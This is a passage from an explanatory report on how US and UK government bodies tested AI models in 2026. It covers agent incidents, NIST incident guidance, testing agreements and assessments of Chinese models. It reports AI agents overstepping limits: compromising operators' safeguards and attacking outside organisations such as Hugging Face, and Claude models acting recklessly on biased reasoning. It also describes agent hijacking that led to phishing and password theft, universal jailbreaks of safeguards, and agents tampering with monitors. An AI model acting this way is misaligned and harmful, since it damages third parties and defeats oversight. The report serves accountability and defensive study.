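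In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered before METR had read the files. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Incident | Who found it | When it became public | Who investigated |
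|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's cyber ranges | The institute's security team | August 4, a week after the alert | The institute, with a METR review planned |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | July, first from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Three Claude incidents | Anthropic, in old transcripts | July 30 | Anthropic, then METR |
| Fourth Claude incident | Anthropic, while preparing for METR | September, about eight months after it happened | Anthropic, then METR |
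| OpenAI's models in Irregular's test | Irregular | August 4 | Irregular and OpenAI |

The institute reported relatively quickly, and Obsolete judged its report more informative than OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. But a quick report may be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, the company concluded that the models had been reckless and their reasoning biased. It also admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

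In other cases, the people affected found out much later. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder counts roughly 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, about half of them involving outsiders. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. The co-founder's firm sells security services, so it has an interest in the problem, but long delays still matter because victims who don't know about a break-in can't change stolen passwords.

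### The American guidance

On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. The US center developed them with the other two agencies. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets them out in five stages: prepare (1–2), detect (3–4), respond (5–6), recover (7) and report (8–10). In brief, an organization should:

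1. Limit each agent to the systems, tools and network addresses that its task requires.
2. Prepare staff through drills, assess the risks, bring in outside auditors, and start only when senior leaders are satisfied.
3. Monitor the agent's reasoning and actions, the software around it, and the network.
4. Test the monitors and keep agents from tampering with them or their logs.
5. Preserve and analyze the evidence, including logs and the model itself.
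6. Shut down the agent involved and pause similar ones.
7. Repair the containment and check that it works before restarting.
8. Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target.
9. Meet any legal duty to report, and voluntarily share details with the US center and the NSA.
10. Tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. The rules can be implicit, so the July attack would count even though the institute hadn't forbidden it. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, so if a developer's coding assistant had obeyed the Mythos 5 agent's hidden instructions, the assistant's actions would not have been a separate control incident.

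The first and third practices address the institute's two main failures, open network access and the lack of live monitoring. The second goes further than most testers had, because it brings in outside auditors before anything has gone wrong. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* specifies that the auditors should examine an organization's controls, monitoring and incident detection methods. A tester can ignore all ten practices without penalty unless some other law applies.

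TechRadar's contributor objects that the guidance is written for laboratories and leaves out their victims. The objection is partly unfair, since its eighth practice is for laboratories to notify victims. But the guidance gives a company like Hugging Face little help in spotting an agent that has already got into its systems. NIST plans broader guidance on AI incidents, including an update of its main incident-response manual, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

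### Who inspects a government tester?

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. The UK institute failed in this way even though it is publicly run. To measure a model's full abilities, a state testing body has to handle the same dangerous agents as the developer, and it can make the same mistakes.

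The institute had no product to defend, which may have made it easier to publish quickly. But it investigated itself and chose its own outside reviewer, METR, which is independent of the British government though it relies on the institute's Inspect software for evaluations. The institute also declined Scientific American's interview requests.

Anthropic has given more detail about METR's outside inspection of its incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The institute could offer its reviewer similar terms, with security clearance where the tests are secret.

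Under the new US guidance, organizations should report incidents to the US center, which also runs its own tests. If one of the center's agents attacked an outsider, the center would be reporting partly to itself. The NSA would also receive the report, but it helped write the guidance and belongs to the center's testing task force. An inspector from outside that group could better question whether the test should have gone ahead.

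## The US center and its voluntary agreements with AI companies

The US center can't order a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements to get models before release. By May 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### From two agreements to five

The center signed its first two agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda of understanding under which OpenAI and Anthropic would give the center access to major new models before and after their release. The center would work with each company on measuring dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks, and suggest safety improvements in consultation with the UK institute. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety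 Institute* that such memoranda record what both sides intend to do but don't legally bind them.

In April 2024, the American and British governments agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of the year, their institutes had jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Britain's AI Security Institute published accounts of both evaluations.

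Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the voluntary agreements when he renamed the center in June 2025. According to Investing News Network, he also told it to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security and to assess foreign models. The center then renegotiated its agreements to reflect his instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

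On May 5, 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The stated purpose of the first agreements, in 2024, was research on safety across a range of risks, but NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* focuses on national security. It adds that the new agreements help the government understand the state of international competition in AI.

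Microsoft also signed an agreement with the UK institute on the same day. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a plan to work with the US center on better ways to test models for unexpected behavior, misuse and failure, including shared datasets and procedures that others can repeat. The UK agreement covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots affect people in sensitive conversations. Microsoft says it needs governments for national-security testing because they have expertise it lacks. Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* reports that Google declined to discuss its agreement and xAI didn't respond to questions.

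### How testing works under the agreements

A company gives the center access to a model before launch, often to a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Specialists from other agencies may join the evaluation. The center tells the company what it found, and the company decides whether to change anything. The center can also test the model after release, without a launch deadline.

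The specialists come mainly through a task force that the center leads, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). When it began in November 2024, its members included the National Security Agency, the Energy Department's laboratories, the Pentagon's AI office, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. NIST lists the task force's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, which are more than a small center could cover with its own experts. Members contribute experts and equipment, and they develop benchmarks and carry out red-teaming together.

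The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so testers can ask questions that would themselves give away secrets. But the center can't publish classified results, and it may be unable to tell a company's engineers exactly which answer was dangerous unless they have security clearance.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that hadn't been released. That is about two a month since the first agreements. NIST's announcement doesn't list the evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how many took place before a release or how thorough each one was.

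### What the public texts leave out

NIST's two announcements summarize the agreements but don't specify whether the center or a company needs the other's consent to publish results. Practice has varied. The testers themselves reported on the 2024 joint evaluations, but readers learned about the center's tests of GPT-5.5 from an OpenAI summary that contained no scores.

The announcements also don't cover what happens if a company withdraws. Because the 2024 memoranda weren't legally binding, OpenAI or Anthropic could probably have stopped sending models without a penalty, and no published term required anyone to announce the withdrawal. A company that withdrew without announcing it could keep benefiting from the public's belief that the government tests its models.

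Other gaps affect the quality of the tests. The announcements set no minimum number of days with a model, don't specify who pays for the computing, and don't give the center a right to choose the tests. The 2024 announcement promises access to "major new models" without defining "major", so a company could treat a large improvement as a minor update. The only response to bad results that the 2026 announcement mentions is "voluntary product improvements". It doesn't stop a company from launching a model that the center is still testing.

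NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible because AI is advancing quickly. That is a good reason to leave out test methods, which may be out of date within months, but a poor one for leaving the public unsure about publication and withdrawal, which don't depend on the technology. However, vague terms probably make companies more willing to sign.

By May 11, six days after publishing its announcement of the agreements, the Commerce Department had removed it from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reports that the old link first led to an error page and later to the center's own site. The department didn't explain the removal. NIST's website has an announcement of the agreements, and there is no sign that the removal changed the agreements themselves.

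### The flaws that government testers found in 2025

The best public evidence that these arrangements make products safer came in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that American and British testers had found in their systems.

The US center had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and continued testing it after its launch in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center found two previously unknown security flaws. Its experts first thought the flaws couldn't be exploited, but after more work they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

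The center found these flaws in the released product, so pre-release access didn't keep them from reaching customers, but that access did help the testers learn how the system worked. A team with only a few days might have dismissed both flaws as harmless.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute tested again after each round of changes. OpenAI doesn't say how long these changes took.

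OpenAI gave the institute access that a criminal wouldn't get. It provided unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Without this access, some of the flaws would have been much harder to find. By the end, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

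Both governments' testers also examined Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses before and after the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched some of these. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how long the repairs took or separate the American findings from the British ones.

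The government bodies confirmed that the work took place but left the details to the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both refer readers to the companies' posts. The companies chose which flaws to describe, and neither says how many it left unrepaired. The one-day repair therefore shows that a quick fix is possible, but it doesn't establish how long repairs take on average.

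Still, these accounts are fairly convincing. Both companies admitted weaknesses in products they were selling, and a redesign is expensive to do just for show. The British reports to OpenAI were also in addition to more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards.

In these examples, the companies could also act on the government's findings without giving up much, because repairing a flaw makes a product easier to sell. Neither company describes delaying a launch because of a government result. An agreement that works well for repairs might work badly if a tester concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

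The center's contribution has since become harder to see. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The center may have found some that the companies didn't publish. Sources told Transformer that the center's testing was continuing as before.

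### Two directors in three months

The center's independence from AI companies matters less if the administration in power can remove its director or stop its reports, and both possibilities became real concerns in 2026.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the center. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources cited by the Washington Post and summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were reportedly worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. But the department said Burns was still being onboarded when it selected Chris Fall instead, Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

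In both accounts, the government chose Burns and replaced him within days. They differ on who made the decision and why. If the Post's sources are right, the White House overruled the department on who should run a technical testing body, for reasons that had little to do with Burns's technical ability.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still didn't have one in early November, 16 weeks later.

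### The June limits on publication

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. The center would continue testing internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story.

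The reported motive was concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Some secrecy makes sense, since criminals might learn from a detailed report which model would help them most. But the UK institute published its results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 without releasing its test questions, so a tester can warn the public while withholding dangerous details. Some officials also complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

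Members of both parties objected. On June 26, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Budd (2026) supported a role for the National Security Agency but asked them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's public work on Chinese models helps businesses avoid unsafe ones.

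Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 asking him to justify the departures of both directors, the removal of the web page about the agreements and the reported block on model assessments (Khanna, 2026). He wrote that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, although the department said Fall had resigned from a temporary post. Much of the letter complains that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the center to study these and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

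### Did the center stop publishing?

The center published some work after the reported order to pause, so the Associated Press's November report that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad if taken literally. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model, came out on July 17, more than five weeks after the order. Later that month the center and the UK institute released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. In October the center helped write the guidance on agent incidents. Its partner Scale AI published DualChem in the autumn, though Scale ran the tests itself.

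The center's own assessments of leading American models have disappeared from public view. The simplest explanation is that the pause applied to these assessments, or that officials made exceptions for Chinese models. The public knows about the pause only from press reports, so its exact terms remain uncertain.

The center has defensible reasons to treat Chinese and American models differently. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so a government report about one gives attackers less new information. The center can also get such a model without a company's cooperation. Still, the American public can read its government's criticisms of Chinese models but not of American ones. Accurate reports can mislead readers if the government withholds the ones that might embarrass its own industry.

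The July reports don't address Khanna's complaint either. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 findings covers the model's abilities, safeguards and security, but not censorship.

Meanwhile, the UK institute continued to publish reports on American models. OpenAI had voluntarily given the institute access to GPT-6 Astra before release, and the institute's September report on supply-chain attacks by that model was unwelcome news for the company. Voluntary access and public criticism can therefore coexist, at least for a while.

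### A sixth of the money, or an eighth?

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer gives the UK institute almost six times the center's funding, but it counts about $15 million for the center this year by adding half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which is spread over two years. Both ratios imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff.

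The gap limits what the center can test. At the UK institute's prices, running 20 cyber tasks ten times each with a very high token limit would cost about $50,000 per model. Testing 40 models this way would cost $2 million, a fifth of the center's regular budget, not counting staff or tests for other dangers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that the center lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies, and that the new agreements might help by providing more resources.

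Besides its funding, the center has its own technical staff, which Transformer describes as among the strongest in Washington, and experts it can borrow through TRAINS. Its staff includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But the borrowed experts have other jobs, and the agencies that lend them can take them back.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to the news site The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

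On November 8 the Associated Press added that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials. This may be a looser form of the October plan or a separate arrangement. Either way, the staff of a measurement agency would answer to political appointees outside it, without a formal change that Congress could examine.

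Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objected to treating model safety as a national-security matter. He believes this favors secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

The case for moving closer is that the center has too little influence where it is. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Events earlier in the year support part of this argument. When the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the center seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and according to Transformer its evaluations had little effect on the decision. Senior officials close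 to the president debated the matter among themselves. If the center's staff reported directly to two of the people in such discussions, their test results might at least be read. Supporters also hope that a higher profile would bring more money.

Britain offers some support for this view. The UK institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute has more money than the US center and apparently more influence across government. Despite these close ties to political leaders, it still publishes results that companies might dislike.

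But the comparison with Britain also shows what the US center lacks. Cairncross, one of the two officials who would supervise the center's staff, reportedly helped stop its public reports, and the White House reportedly removed a director because of a former employer. So far there is more evidence that the arrangement gives officials control over the center than that it gives the center more influence, and there is no sign of the extra money. That could change, since the arrangement is new. A permanent director and a report critical of an American model would be good evidence that it had.

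Political control could also damage the agreements. A developer shares unreleased models, sometimes with their safeguards removed, because it expects a technical assessment. If it believes the results may be used against it in a dispute with the White House, it can share less or stop. Anthropic has the most reason to worry because the administration has designated it a supply-chain risk, but its agreement was still in force in May.

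Congress could give the center more protection. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June, would write the center's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, at most a quarter of the UK institute's. It would also order a study of moving the center out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency. A legal mandate would make the center harder to abolish or ignore. The law would also need rules on appointments and publication to keep a future White House from removing the center's director within days or holding back its reports.

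## American and British government tests of Chinese models

A state testing body can run an open-weight model on its own computers for as long as it likes and publish the results, all without the developer's agreement. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the US center and the UK institute can test them this way. But the public gets the weights at the same time as the testers, and nobody can recall them if the tests find problems.

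The tester's own government can block publication, even though the developer can't. A former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department wrote in Just Security that the US center tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, within a week of its release in January 2025. The results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

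In September 2025 the center published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

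The gap in security was larger. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions that divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

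A ratio like "12 times" is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. It is also easily repeated without its qualifications. In June 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that "DeepSeek-based agents" were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, without limiting the claim to R1-0528, even though DeepSeek had released a new model by then.

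On political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The center also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini.

In a December report, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It trailed GPT-5 on the Cybench hacking exercises, solving 40% compared with 74%, but about matched it on a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 93% compared with 92%.

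Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A company that uses the model only in English therefore has less reason to worry about these answers than one with Chinese-speaking customers. The test covers only one government's talking points, so it can't show whether American models favor their own government's claims.

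### Eight months behind, or two?

The center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models released about two months earlier, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The center's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 explain most of the disagreement:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
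|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 72% | 74% |
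| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 94% | 96% |

On the last six benchmarks the two models average 87% and 88%, so a tester who used only those would agree with DeepSeek. Opus 4.6 leads by 14 to 17 points on each of the other three, including two whose questions outsiders can't get.

There are at least two possible reasons for the pattern. V4 Pro may have trained on questions like the public ones, which would inflate its scores on them. Or it may really be better at mathematics than at long tasks with tools. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The hacking exercises are public and still show a large gap, which suggests that leaked questions don't fully explain the pattern.

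### How to calculate a lag

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Fitting abilities and difficulties to all the results together makes it possible to compare models that attempted different tasks. The center gives each of five subjects equal weight, then converts abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

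On that scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. The 199-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(199/400), or about 3.1. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the method predicts that Opus 4.6 will solve it about 76% of the time and that GPT-5.5, which scored 1,260, will solve it about 93% of the time.

The center also draws a trend line through the scores of the best American models at their release dates. A Chinese model's lag is the time since that line passed its score:

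lag = (U − C) / g,

where U is the height of the American line when the Chinese model comes out, C is the Chinese model's score and g is the number of points the American line gains each month.

Suppose the American line stands at 1,100 points in April and rises by 50 points a month. A Chinese model released that month with 800 points is 300 points below the line. Its lag is 300 / 50 = 6 months, because the American line was at 800 the previous October.

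The margin of error for V4 Pro's score was 28 points, which would change the lag in this example by only about half a month. But choosing benchmarks that lowered the Chinese model's score by 100 points would increase the lag by two months. The choice of tests can therefore matter much more than the reported random error.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the leading model is. If American models' progress doubled from 50 to 100 points a month and Chinese models stayed six months behind, the difference in ability would grow from 300 points to 600.

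### The British estimate

The UK institute measures the lag more simply, by finding the earlier closed model that did about as well on the same tests. Its first public analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put open models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks in mid-2026. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

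Both ends of the new range come from GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tests of particular skills, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On the simulated network attack The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best cyber models even when it was new. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this attack, which is outside the institute's headline range.

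The institute couldn't tell whether the open models got stuck on the long attack because they lacked a cyber skill or because they lost track of the larger task. It has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the longer lag it found there as weaker evidence.

The lag has plausibly narrowed since 2025, but this isn't firmly established. The recent figures are based on two models, and the institute hasn't published the earlier tests in detail. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' abilities, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

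The lag gives people who defend computer networks time to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities in a model that no company monitors.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The US center and the UK institute published a joint assessment on July 23, so they tested the model before anyone could download it. They could run only a few cyber tests because of the way K3 was hosted.

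One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven. The 95% Wilson interval for K3's true success rate is 2% to 40%. NIST reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

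K3 looked much closer to the American models on general tests. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it ranked third in the world that July on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, though it had dropped to ninth by September. Someone who read only the index would have underestimated the American lead in cyber-attacks, but the joint assessment alone might have made the lead in everything else look larger than it was.

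### Science or industrial policy?

The Trump administration ordered these tests as part of its AI Action Plan, and its officials have used the results to promote American products. In NIST's announcement of the 2025 report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and described relying on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". After the K3 assessment, he posted that the model "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", according to an anonymous note on Damus (2026). The note's criticism is that Lutnick left out K3's improvement over GLM-5.2 and the coming release of K3's weights.

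His claim was accurate but incomplete. The center's methods can't prevent a minister from quoting only the convenient parts of a report, and they can't correct for the fact that the center has said nothing about American models since June.

Other criticisms concern the tests themselves, and the center's later reports answer some of them. The center chose its overall set of benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, so it didn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark to check that it had set the model up correctly. To avoid putting GLM-5.2 at a disadvantage, it used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Without the prompt, the scores would have been 5–10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

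Some findings were also unwelcome to the administration. None of the public hijacking attacks that the center tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, and the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. It did help build attacks when the request didn't sound malicious, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The choice of comparison models still affects the results, especially on cost. In 2025 the center highlighted that DeepSeek cost more than a comparable American model. For V4 Pro, it published its rule for choosing a comparison model, which excluded American models that were much weaker or much more expensive per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro was cheaper than it on five of seven benchmarks. The UK institute compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which performed equally well on short cyber tasks, and found that V4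 Pro cost $0.28 per solved task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

These differences affect policy. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that low cost was one of the main reasons American companies were adopting Chinese open models, and recommended building an American alternative, which a reader of the 2025 headline might have thought already existed.

The published methods for comparing safeguards don't show whether the differences come from Chinese training or from open weights. In the GLM-5.2 report, the American models were all closed and had their developers' filters switched on, while the Chinese models were open-weight and ran without added filters. This fairly represents what customers get if they run the Chinese models themselves, but separating the two causes would require testing an American open-weight model under the same conditions.

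Other testers can try their own questions on the same weights, which makes the withheld questions less of a problem. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber ability in both the UK institute's private tasks and the center's separate set of benchmarks. For overall ability, the center matched GLM-5.2 with a model from December, six months before GLM-5.2's release.

British participation makes deliberate distortion less likely, though Britain is an American ally and might share some American assumptions. The UK institute also had little experience publishing on Chinese models. According to Just Security, its publications covered only American systems until 2026, and K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment.

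Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, provided a better check because its developer and two governments all reported scores on ExploitBench. Japan's AI Safety Institute gave it 8.34 points out of 16, close to Z.ai's figure of about 8.70. The US center published a higher score, about 9.8, but it counted the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. These figures appear in the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

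Japan's first attempt gave GLM-5.3 a score of only 0.61. The testers found in the logs that the model had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, including whether the model received its earlier reasoning again at each step, and the score rose to 8.34. If they had published the first score, a setup error would have made GLM-5.3 look harmless, even without any political motive.

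On this evidence, the center's capability scores are fairly trustworthy, and its later reports are better than the first. Its claims about cost and safeguards depend more on which American models it picks for comparison, and the ministers' summaries are the least reliable.

### When a company tests a rival

Companies have commercial reasons to test Chinese models. In September 2026 Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

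Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments conclude that open ones are dangerous. OpenAI has the same interest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills after GLM-5.3 came out, and that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model.

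Some of Anthropic's results were less convenient for the company. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). That difference is small enough to be chance. Mythos Preview was only four months older, so on this benchmark the Chinese lag was at the short end of the British estimate, even after the large American advance in April.

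Outsiders can repeat Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 using the model's public weights. They can repeat the comparison tests of Claude only through Anthropic's own service, where the company controls the filters and can ban anyone who tries.

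## The 2026 US executive order and the companies' accord

Governments can test an open-weight model without permission, but they still need the developer's cooperation to test a closed American model. In 2026 the Trump administration backed two voluntary arrangements for checking such models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, invites companies to let government agencies test a model's cyber abilities in secret. In the White House accord of September 29, six companies promised to monitor their own models and hire outside auditors to check the monitoring.

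### How a review works under the order

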